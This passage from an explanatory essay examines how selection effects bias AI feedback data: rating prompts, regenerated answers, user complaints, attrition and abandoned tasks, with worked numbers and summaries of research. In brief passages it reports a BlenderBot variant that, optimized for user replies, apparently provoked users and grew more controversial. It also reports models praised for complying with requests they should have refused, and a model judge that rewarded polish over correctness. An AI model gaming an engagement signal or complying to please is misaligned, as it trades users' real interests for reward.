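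The size of the overestimate depends on the 60 percent of users who ignored even the prominent request. Without assumptions about them, q could be anywhere from 26 to 86 percent. If the prominent request raised the chance of answering by the same number of percentage points for satisfied and dissatisfied users, q would be 60 percent, the share of the extra respondents who were satisfied. But satisfaction might keep dropping by ten points with each further fifth of users, from 70 and 60 percent to 50, 40 and 30 percent, in which case q would be 50 percent.

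These results fit both explanations. Adding a second version of the request raises the number of counts from two to four, but it also raises the number of unknowns from three to five, because each version has its own r+ and r−. A third, more prominent version would show whether satisfaction keeps falling among the next most reluctant users, but some extrapolation would still be needed as long as anyone refuses to give a rating.

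The calculation also assumes that the prominent request doesn't put off anyone who would have answered the plain one. More importantly, it assumes that the request changes only whether people respond, not how satisfied they are or how carefully they answer. An annoying pop-up can break both assumptions. If it irritates one in ten of the users who would have answered positively into answering negatively, positive answers fall from 26 to 23.4 percent of everyone asked, and the extra respondents appear to be 47 percent satisfied instead of 60. The pop-up lowered the overall satisfaction rate by 6.5 points, but the estimate for the extra respondents is off by 13 points because the calculation attributes the whole drop to them, and they are only half of those who answered.

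Some ChatGPT users react badly to OpenAI's requests to compare two answers. In the forum post *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one user reports often skipping the comparison or picking an answer at random when short of time. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another reports deleting the chat whenever the request appears, which removes the conversation as well as the rating. Two complaints can't show how common this is, and people who post on a company's forum about its feedback requests are hardly typical users. But they show how a request can lead to random ratings and deleted conversations, as well as fewer responses. Rewards carry a similar risk, since people may click anything to collect them.

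A company can partly check for such effects by comparing behavior it logs for all users. If users who see the prominent request close their conversations sooner than those who see the plain one, the request has changed their behavior as well as brought in extra answers. Equal behavior in the two halves would be reassuring but would not rule out careless clicking.

### Requests that follow an event

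Products often prompt users for ratings after particular events, such as a long session, an error or a completed task, instead of at random. This can make sense, for instance when engineers want to study errors. But the trigger determines which sessions enter the data, even if everyone who is prompted responds.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions with a coding assistant, users finish the task in 600, and 90 percent of those sessions are satisfactory. Of the 400 sessions in which users do not finish, 30 percent are satisfactory. Overall satisfaction is 66 percent, but a survey shown only at completion would measure 90 percent.

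The trigger can even make a better model look worse. Suppose a new version lets users finish 150 tasks that they previously couldn't, and nothing else changes. These tasks are hard and the results a bit rough, so only 70 percent of the sessions are satisfactory. Overall satisfaction rises from 66 to 72 percent, but the survey's figure falls from 90 to 86 percent because it now includes the harder tasks.

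Long sessions are more ambiguous, since a user may stay for three hours because the work is going well or because the assistant keeps breaking the code. If a rating request appears after an error, the error is fresh in the user's mind, so the timing may affect the rating itself as well as which moments get rated.

If a trigger, such as an error, only makes a rating request more likely, an analyst can correct for the selection. A company could ask for ratings in 5 percent of sessions with an error and 1 percent of the rest, then count each rating from an error-free session five times as heavily. If it never asks in error-free sessions, weighting can't make up for the missing ratings.

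In Claude Code, the model can start a request for feedback. By default, Anthropic lets Claude draft feedback for the user to review, and a card appears above the prompt for each new draft, up to three per session. The model under review therefore influences which problems reach Anthropic, and a new version might draft feedback in different situations. If the number of reports changes between versions, the cause could be a change in drafting rather than in the quality of the work.

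Employers can also choose who is asked. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains how administrators on its Enterprise plan can ask their users short questions about Claude and decide who sees them. Employees might also answer an employer's survey more cautiously than an anonymous one.

### Why people hold back

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why people give assistants so little useful feedback, counting written corrections as well as ratings. They interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, including teachers and retired people, had little experience using assistants for complex tasks.

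The inexperienced users often gave up when a conversation went wrong. Several did not know that they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Asking people like these for feedback would remove that obstacle.

The experienced users had other reasons for not giving feedback, which a pop-up would not address. Many found it hard to put into words what was wrong with an answer. Some had tried correcting the assistant but got an apology and the same answer again. It was often quicker to repeat the prompt, start a new chat, try another company's model or fix the result by hand. One user stopped giving feedback once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice.

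These accounts suggest that a user might correct a small mistake but silently abandon a hopeless session. If so, the worst failures are underrepresented even among the complaints, and r− varies with the severity of the failure, although analysts usually treat it as a single number. Sixteen interviews aren't enough to measure this pattern.

Sharma and colleagues grouped the obstacles into four barriers: the assistant's answers stray from the user's goal, its claims are hard to check, and users struggle to express what is wrong and give too little detail. They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with tools meant to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions, or ask for an explanation of an answer. A separate panel showed model-generated questions to help them turn a vague complaint into a specific instruction.

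Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, in an hour-long session. The researchers coded every message in which a participant evaluated or corrected the assistant's work:

| Measure of feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Say specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Are clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (difference not significant) |
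| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The gains in relevance and detail are large. Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, since the software attached them to the user's message. Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them. The study measured the quality and length of the feedback, not what share of users would give any, and its participants were volunteers doing tasks that required them to correct the assistant. A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how much a similar interface would raise its response rate.

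Participants rated their satisfaction with the output almost the same in both conditions, at 3.87 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.91 with FeedbackGPT. This weakly supports the assumption that collecting more feedback leaves satisfaction unchanged, although 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Sharma and colleagues also cite a study that counts against the assumption, in which Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) reported that asking users for feedback on a machine-learning system reduced their trust in it and their impressions of its accuracy. If the same is true of assistants, even a well-designed request will lower some of the ratings it collects. A company comparing a prominent request with a plain one could then wrongly attribute part of that drop to the views of its more reluctant users.

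## Regenerated answers and follow-up messages as feedback

Users also react to answers without being asked. Many chat products have a button that makes the model answer the same prompt again. If the tenant presses it and then copies the second letter, the log contains one prompt, two letters and a hint that she preferred the second. Engineers can turn this into a training pair by marking the first letter as rejected and the second as preferred.

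When a user regenerates an answer, the old and new versions respond to the same prompt from the same person, which limits confounding. But labeling the last version as the preferred one requires guessing why the user regenerated and why they stopped. People regenerate birthday poems out of curiosity, and someone who stops after four bad letters has probably given up.

Even if both guesses are right, the pairs come mostly from prompts where the first answer happened to be bad. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 prompts and satisfies the user 70 percent of the time. Users regenerate 5 percent of the satisfactory answers and 30 percent of the unsatisfactory ones, which makes 1,250 pairs. The same model writes the second answers, so they are also satisfactory 70 percent of the time:

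| First answer | Second answer | Pairs | Is the second one better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | 630 | Yes |
| Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | 270 | No difference |
| Satisfactory | Satisfactory | 245 | No difference |
| Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | 105 | No, it is worse |

If all 10,000 users had seen two answers, the second would have been better 2,100 times and worse 2,100 times. Among the regenerated pairs, the second is better 630 times and worse 105 times. It is therefore better in 86 percent of the pairs that differ in quality, but the labeling rule marks it as better in all of them.

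This bias does limited harm if the model and its settings stay the same. A reward model then has no way to tell second answers from first ones, and it learns from 630 correct labels and 105 wrong ones that satisfactory answers are better. Let g+ and g− be the chances that a user regenerates a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory answer. Then

correct labels / wrong labels = (1 − q) g− q / (q g+ (1 − q)) = g− / g+,

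which is 6 in the example. If users regenerated 20 percent of satisfactory answers, as they might with poems, the ratio would fall to 1.5. If they regenerated good and bad answers equally often, the labels would say nothing about quality. The log doesn't record g+ or g−, just as it doesn't record r+ or r−.

The harm is greater if second answers differ systematically from first ones. Suppose the button sends the prompt to another model, which satisfies users only 60 percent of the time. In a fair comparison, this model would win 39 percent of the pairs in which only one answer satisfies the user. Among the regenerated pairs it wins 540 and loses 140, or 79 percent, so a reward model trained on them would learn to favor the worse model's style.

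Users who give up add further errors. If users respond to the second answer as they did to the first, about a quarter of those who stop after two answers are still dissatisfied, but the rule counts their last answer as a success.

Search engines use similar inferences. *Query Chains*, a paper on web search, includes a rule that if a user clicks the first result and not the second, the first is probably more relevant. Users typically look at both results before clicking, so they can compare them, but the rule was still right only about 63 percent of the time, give or take 16 points. By contrast, a tenant who keeps the first letter an assistant writes never sees a second one, so she can't compare the two.

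### Labeling what users type next

Many users type their reactions instead of pressing a button. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these messages into five types: rephrasing the request, correcting an error, complaining without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise or thanks. One author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Those 77 chats held 101 cases of feedback, and only nine were positive.

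The researchers then had a language model find and label such messages. In the conversations they had read, it flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly (a precision of 43 percent), and found 58 percent of the real cases. On the whole collection, it produced about 174,000 examples, with about 15 negative for each positive. If the precision was the same there, only about 75,000 of these would be real feedback. The researchers consider many of the false alarms debatable and still useful for training.

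To test this, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78 percent of the time. But the original model had never learned to chat, and a model trained on randomly chosen conversations was preferred to it 75 percent of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from training on any conversations, and selecting praised answers added perhaps three points.

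Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest turning a rephrased request into a training pair, assuming that the answer to the second wording is better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested a similar assumption on conversations in which a user had criticized an answer. A reward model given both the request and the criticism scored the later answer higher in 58 percent of cases from the LMSYS collection and 74 percent from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. By that measure, always preferring the later answer would mislabel about two-fifths of the LMSYS pairs and a quarter of the WildChat pairs.

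*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption by replacing the later answer with one written by GPT-4. GPT-4 first searched 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found at least one sign in about 12.8 percent of them. It then summarized what the user wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The new answer became the preferred one and the answer that had drawn the complaint became the rejected one, which gave 20,281 pairs. The user never saw the preferred answer, so its label depends on GPT-4's reading of the complaint. The list of signs also has a selection effect, because it derives from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

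Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4 to 32.4 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions. A control model trained on GPT-4's answers to UltraFeedback prompts reached 30.5 percent, so the complaints explain little of that gain. The advantage over the control was larger for another model, Qwen 2, when it wrote its own training answers (36.1 versus 29.2 percent), but when GPT-4 wrote them, the control did slightly better on two of three benchmarks.

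Nam and colleagues also measured the tone of developers' prompts in Cider Chat, Google's coding assistant. A language model classified 7 percent of all turns as negative and 1 percent as positive. Together, these were over 13 times as many turns as the developers had rated with a thumbs up or down. Pasted error messages often looked like anger, so the researchers had to separate them from the developers' own words. They also excluded the first prompt of each conversation because it doesn't respond to an answer, so the third of conversations with only one prompt were left out entirely.

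Two of the researchers checked samples of 50 turns by hand. They agreed with 85 percent of the negative labels, 69 percent of the positive ones and 75 percent of the neutral ones. If the neutral sample is typical, about 19 percent of all turns contained a sentiment that the classifier missed, more than twice the 8 percent in which it detected one. Negative conversations were also longer, at about 10 turns compared with 4 for neutral ones, so a single negative conversation can supply several training examples.

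A newer method, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), needs no classifier. It compares the probability the model gave each token in its answer with the probability it would give that token given the user's reply. For example, a user might ask for a yes or no, get a longer answer and complain. Training then discourages the tokens that the complaint makes less likely. The method can use replies that fit none of the five types, but it still requires the user to reply.

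### What a signal rewards

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot for casual conversation that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of its messages to test several definitions of a good message. One definition counted a message as good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words, and others required a positive or joyful reply of at least five words.

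For each definition, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would count as good. They then sampled 20 possible messages from a smaller BlenderBot model and chose the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared the results with the original bot's messages, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits:

| Signal | Wins minus losses against the original bot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
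|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the gains for long replies and joyful replies were statistically significant. Pang and colleagues suggest that optimizing for replies may have led the bot to provoke people into answering. The reply signal also counts the last message of every conversation as bad, even when the user left satisfied. A company that looked only at the crowdworkers' preferences would choose the 20-word signal and get a less friendly bot.

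Rewarding a model when users reply happily is also risky, because users may be pleased by responses the model shouldn't have given. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 30 percent of BlenderBot's users sent toxic messages or tried to trick the bot. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both of their collections. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

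### Failures that nobody mentions

Methods that rely on follow-up messages miss users who notice a mistake and say nothing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out a category called "Ignore and Continue" because identifying such cases requires knowing that the answer was wrong. They cite an older set of 100 chatbot conversations in which annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 instances of feedback.

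BlenderBot's users left many more failures unmarked than they marked. Crowdworkers judged a sample of messages that nobody had rated and called 17.5 percent of them bad. At that rate, the data that Xu and colleagues analyzed would contain about 460,000 unrated bad messages, compared with about 56,000 messages that users gave a thumbs-down.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for silent failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. They used language models to tag each conversation for signs of trouble and then to classify it as failed or not based on the tags. This method classified 63 percent of the conversations as failures. In 79 percent of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12 percent the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing with the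 goal unmet. Another was the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer because it sounds certain. Such a user might even thank the assistant, and a classifier would record the thanks as praise.

These figures are rough because nobody asked the users whether the answers were good enough. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message, and a person who leaves after one answer may have been satisfied with it. Among longer conversations, 50 percent of the failures were invisible.

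The WildChat answers also came from models from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because each exchange ended with the model's answer, so the user had no chance to complain.

Some users are much more likely than others to speak up about failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same two researchers graded how skillfully people used the assistant in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The most skilled users brought harder tasks and had failures in 64 percent of their conversations, compared with 24 percent for the least skilled. Among the most skilled users, 59 percent of failures were visible, compared with 12 percent among the least skilled. The most skilled users therefore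 had about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations and the least skilled about 3, a ratio of 13 to 1, while the ratio for all failures was less than 3 to 1. A company that trains on complaints would hear far more about skilled users' problems than their share of the failures warrants.

Part of this gap comes from how skill was graded, because pushing back and refining counted as signs of skill and passive acceptance counted as a sign of lacking it. Skilled users may also leave some problems unreported. In the interviews described earlier, experienced users often found it quicker to fix a result by hand. If the tenant corrects the notice period in her own word processor, the log looks the same as it would if the letter had needed no correction.

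### The dispute over training on complaints

Researchers disagree about how useful complaints are even when users do make them. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on answers written by the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Some answers were for random prompts and others for prompts where a user had criticized the original answer. For the criticized prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers both with and without seeing the criticism. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder questions from real users. With WildChat as the source, the scores were as follows (higher is better):

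| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticized prompts, criticism hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticized prompts, criticism shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS as the source, using the criticism again lowered the WildBench scores, and on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

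Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints help but the model judges do not detect the improvement. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions and had two models revise the answers with and without a simulated user's correction. The correction raised the share of repaired answers from 86 to 96 percent for the larger model and from 49 to 81 percent for the smaller one. With complaints from real conversations, the shares rose from 70 to 89 percent and from 26 to 53 percent, respectively.

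A model judge that compared the two revisions of the real answers still preferred those written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. In the experiment with planted errors, the revisions written without feedback contained more style changes, and the researchers think the judge rewarded polish over correctness.

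The results with planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong. Human checks of whether an answer had been repaired agreed well with the model's verdicts on planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (kappa = 0.24). The figures of 34 and 54 percent depend on the less reliable verdicts on real conversations. Even with planted errors, the judge made many mistakes, choosing correctly 55 percent of the time for the larger model and 81 percent for the smaller one.

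Liu and colleagues' own data partly support the reply. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers written with and without the criticism. The answers written with it won 19 percent of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48 percent when it was also given the criticism. Giving the reward model the criticism clearly helped those answers, but only enough to make them about even with the others.

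The two papers also measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model fix the answer that prompted it. They trained no model, so they don't show that learning from one person's complaint improves answers to other people, which Liu and colleagues tested. Poor judging could explain some of the drop on WildBench, especially if judges do worse on harder questions. Testing this would require training a model on complaints and having its answers graded by people who can check them.

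Neither paper addresses who gives feedback. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whose preferences to follow. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) had a model discard complaints that reflected personal taste, and it kept 47.9 percent of the complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question. But suppose an assistant gives 100 tenants the same polite letter, 90 are happy with it and say nothing, and ten ask for something firmer. The filter can keep or discard the ten requests, but the data contain no record of the other 90 opinions.

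## Users who leave and tasks they stop bringing

A user who gives up on an assistant stops producing ratings, regenerated answers and complaints. Statisticians call this loss of users over time *attrition*, and it biases the feedback when dissatisfied users leave sooner than satisfied ones. Each month's data then come from a more satisfied group, so the figures can improve even if the assistant hasn't changed.

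Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant in January. Half of them bring tasks it handles well and are satisfied 90 percent of the time. The other half are satisfied 40 percent of the time. People stay from one month to the next at those same rates, nobody new joins, and the model never changes:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served users | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Poorly served users | 500 | 200 | 80 |
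| Average satisfaction in the log | 65% | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Satisfied users per 100 who joined | 65 | 48.5 | 39.7 |

A dashboard would show a 17-point gain over two months in which more than half the users left. By March the log contains about five times as much data from well-served users as from poorly served ones, so a reward model trained on it would mostly learn what the well-served users like.

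The size of the bias depends on how much users differ. When people stay at the same rate as they are satisfied, average satisfaction rises each month by

variance of satisfaction across users / average satisfaction,

which for January is 0.0625 / 0.65, or 9.6 points. If all 1,000 people had been satisfied 65 percent of the time, a third of them would still have left each month, but the average would not have moved.

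Attrition can also hide progress. Suppose 500 new users of each kind join every month. The user base eventually settles at 5,000 well-served users and 833 poorly served ones, and average satisfaction is 83 percent in the log but only 65 percent among newcomers. Engineers then improve the assistant so that poorly served users are satisfied 60 percent of the time and 60 percent of them stay each month. Newcomers' average rises by ten points, to 75 percent. The log's average rises by only about one point, to 84 percent, because more of the poorly served users now stay and keep reporting bad answers.

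Real users also leave because a project ended or an employer bought a different product, and those departures bias the log only if they are related to satisfaction. Surveys of current users also miss people who have left. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat products, found that 100 of its 139 ChatGPT users had started with ChatGPT. It warns that ChatGPT's satisfaction scores may be too high because dissatisfied users have already left, and that novelty may raise the scores of newer products.

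### Do failures drive people away?

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 259,000 queries to two tools in Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant for scientists. One tool finds papers, and the other writes reports with citations. First-time users who encountered an error had a 10 percent chance of returning, compared with 53 percent for those whose first experience was successful.

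At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 newcomers hit an error on their first visit, about 10 of them come back, along with 477 of the other 900. People who hit an error make up 10 percent of the newcomers but only 2 percent of those who return.

Haddad and colleagues call these errors catastrophic, so the result may not apply to answers that are merely wrong or dull. Errors may also be more common on unusual requests from people who would not have returned anyway. Slow answers had a weaker effect. The share of users who never made another query rose by about a tenth when the paper finder took more than a minute. For the report tool, that share hardly changed as long as reports took less than five minutes.

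A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. They randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five errors. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

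Seeing errors therefore made people less willing to use the tool, but the effect was modest. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, one attempt would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Their bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20. This comparison is rough because success also depended on participants' own prompts. Bidding less in a single session is also quite different from abandoning a product.

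Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between frustration and leaving among Google's developers. They compared the tone of each developer's prompts over four weeks with whether the developer used Cider Chat at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in who returned.

The sampling criterion may have weakened the link. The sample included only developers who made more than ten requests over the nine weeks, a threshold based on the median. This excluded anyone who tried the assistant twice, disliked it and left. A developer who quit early could enter the sample only by making more than ten requests first.

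In *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention*, Goel and Hegde (2026) analyze data from more than 20,000 users of an AI agent made by Amplitude, an analytics company that sells software for this kind of analysis. First-time users who had a good first session were about two and a half times as likely to be using the agent four weeks later as those who had a bad one. Among established users, return rates differed by only a few percent between those whose sessions went well and those whose sessions failed.

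In the article's strongest result, newcomers who had a good first session and saved something the agent made returned in the fourth week about three times as often as those who had a good session but saved nothing. That second group returned about twice as often as newcomers whose session failed. These ratios do not show how much the quality of the session mattered, because saving a chart may just be a sign that someone needed a chart.

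Some people keep using assistants despite serious failures. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that errors made little difference to users who felt that AI let them do more. One medical student who got a made-up figure in reply to a question about investing said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

These findings fit together if failures matter most at the beginning, when a newcomer has little else to judge the assistant by. Established users have already experienced failures and stayed, so they are selected for tolerance. A company that studies only them could wrongly conclude that failures don't drive people away, because the users who left over failures are no longer in its data.

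### Tasks that users give up on

Users can also stay but stop bringing the tasks an assistant does badly. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90 percent of writing tasks and 30 percent of spreadsheet tasks. At first people bring equal numbers of each, but they gradually learn what works, and spreadsheets fall to a fifth of requests. The logged success rate rises from 60 to 78 percent, although the assistant has not improved at anything.

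The change in requests also affects which improvements look worthwhile:

| | Original demand | Current log |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets' share of requests | 50% | 20% |
| Overall success | 60% | 78% |
| Gain from raising spreadsheet success to 90% | 30 points | 12 points |
| Gain from raising spreadsheet success to 50% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Gain from raising writing success to 96% | 3 points | 4.8 points |

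A small improvement in writing looks more valuable on the current log than a substantial improvement in spreadsheets. The spreadsheet improvement is more than three times as valuable as the writing improvement when measured by what people originally wanted. If the company relies on the log, it will improve writing, and users will have even less reason to bring their spreadsheets.

A successful fix can also lower the overall success rate in the log. If engineers raise the success rate on spreadsheet tasks to 50 percent and users hear about it, these tasks might return to half of all requests. The overall rate would then fall from 78 to 70 percent, even though the rate has not fallen for any kind of task.

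A task's share of requests can fall even if users have not given up on it. If spreadsheet requests stay at 500 a month while writing requests grow from 500 to 2,000, the spreadsheet share falls from half to a fifth. Counting requests per user would distinguish this from people no longer asking. But even a fall in that count could mean that people had finished their spreadsheets or that their spreadsheet program had added a feature they needed.

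Two government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Teams and other office programs, show that people use an assistant less for tasks where it disappoints them, and that the reason is hard to establish. *Employee-related outcomes*, which covers the Australian trial, reports that Copilot disappointed people most often in Excel, where almost a third of respondents said it had not met their expectations. Only 20 percent used it for data analysis in Excel at least a few times a month, compared with 71 percent who used it to summarize documents in Word. Some people who seldom used Copilot said they had stopped after a poor first experience, or because checking its work took longer than doing the job themselves.

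Participants gave those explanations in a survey, and usage logs could not have shown them. Other participants said they forgot Copilot was there, which would look the same in the logs.

In a British government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, no more than 7 percent of license holders used Copilot in Excel on any one day, compared with 10 to 15 percent for Word, Teams and Outlook, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had no data on how often staff used Excel without Copilot, so it could not tell whether they avoided Copilot in Excel or just opened Excel less often.

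*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined online posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for people. When the agent worked on one occasion and failed on another, users tended to keep it but ask less of it, or to change the underlying model. People who post about an agent are an unusual group, and those who lost interest altogether had less reason to post. Still, the posts describe the behavior in the spreadsheet example, which a count of active users would not show.

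### What 12,000 Copilot users did over time

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot, the chat assistant in Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be new users. Most people use the assistant on only a few days, so the researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with at least 50. A language model labeled each conversation's purpose and subject, and whether the assistant had completed the task.

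Heavy users (active on at least 26 days) wrote longer sentences and had longer conversations than light users (active on ten days or fewer). Heavy users also asked more about programming and professional writing and less about travel and shopping. When they asked for a summary, the assistant completed the task 19 percentage points more often than for light users.

Heavy users already behaved differently early on, which suggests that they did not learn these habits only through practice. As in the attrition example, the groups differed from the start and then stayed for different lengths of time, although Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure satisfaction.

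Over the six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of Bing Copilot conversations, requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent, and sentences became about 50 percent longer. An analyst with only these totals might conclude that people were learning to use the assistant for harder work.

Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Individuals changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and the completion rate rose by 2 percent at most. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Among short-term users, those who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Most of the population's change therefore came from new arrivals rather than individual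 learning.

The number of different purposes and subjects each person brought to the assistant also fell, by roughly 10 to 30 percent between the first and last quarters of their active days. People may have dropped tasks that had gone badly, or they may have tried several things out of curiosity and kept the ones they needed. Hicke and Tomlinson did not test whether people dropped the tasks that had failed, so the study does not show that failure caused the narrowing. The number of different subjects also depends on how many conversations a person has, so someone who chats less on each active day will appear to narrow their use.

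The completion labels are unreliable. The two researchers hand-labeled 300 conversations from a different collection and agreed on only 62 percent of them (kappa = 0.25). The language model's labels matched one researcher's on 52 percent and the other's on 39 percent. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that the model had labeled incomplete. They estimate that the model's labels would match theirs on 72 and 81 percent of a typical mix of conversations.

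Many disputed conversations contained no real task, as when a user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a rough sign of how concrete a request is. Heavy users' higher completion rate may partly reflect more specific requests.

The study's data also cannot show who left for good. A person who stopped using the assistant in August may have given up or come back in October, after the data ended. Someone who joined in the last week of September counts as a light user, however keen they were. The light group therefore mixes people who lost interest with people who had just joined.

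### Learning or survival?

The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, seems to suggest that users get better at using Claude with experience. Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones, using conversations from one week in February, and had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

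Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with experience. It also warns of survivorship bias, because it cannot observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped. Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 80 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If twice as many of the first group remain after six months, the average rises to 70 percent, even though no individual user's success rate has changed.

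Comparing people who do the same task does not solve this problem, because among people who use Claude for financial analysis, those who get poor results are still more likely to leave. Hicke and Tomlinson found small changes within individuals, which also counts against learning as the main explanation, although they studied a different product, almost two years earlier, with a different measure of success. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first conversations, including those who later left.

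Newcomers can also shift the average in either direction. Bing Copilot's later users brought more complex work, while Anthropic's data show that Claude's brought more casual questions, which helped raise personal use from 35 to 42 percent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. So when requests get simpler or harder, a company can't assume that the same people have changed. Those who stay may also change how they phrase requests and what they expect, which the next section discusses.

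### Why public chat collections are unusual

Researchers outside the companies often rely on WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. People used the service through Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

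Even light users of WildChat brought very different requests from light users of Copilot:

| Share of light users' conversations | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

In the full WildChat collection, 39 percent of conversations begin with a long block of text that at least 100 conversations share, which suggests that software sent them. One such template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for almost 146,000 conversations. Most of this activity came after September 2024, a period Hicke and Tomlinson left out of their main comparison. They also had to identify WildChat users by disguised internet addresses, which can merge several people into one user or split one person into several, so the WildChat results on individual users are less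 reliable than those on the mix of topics.

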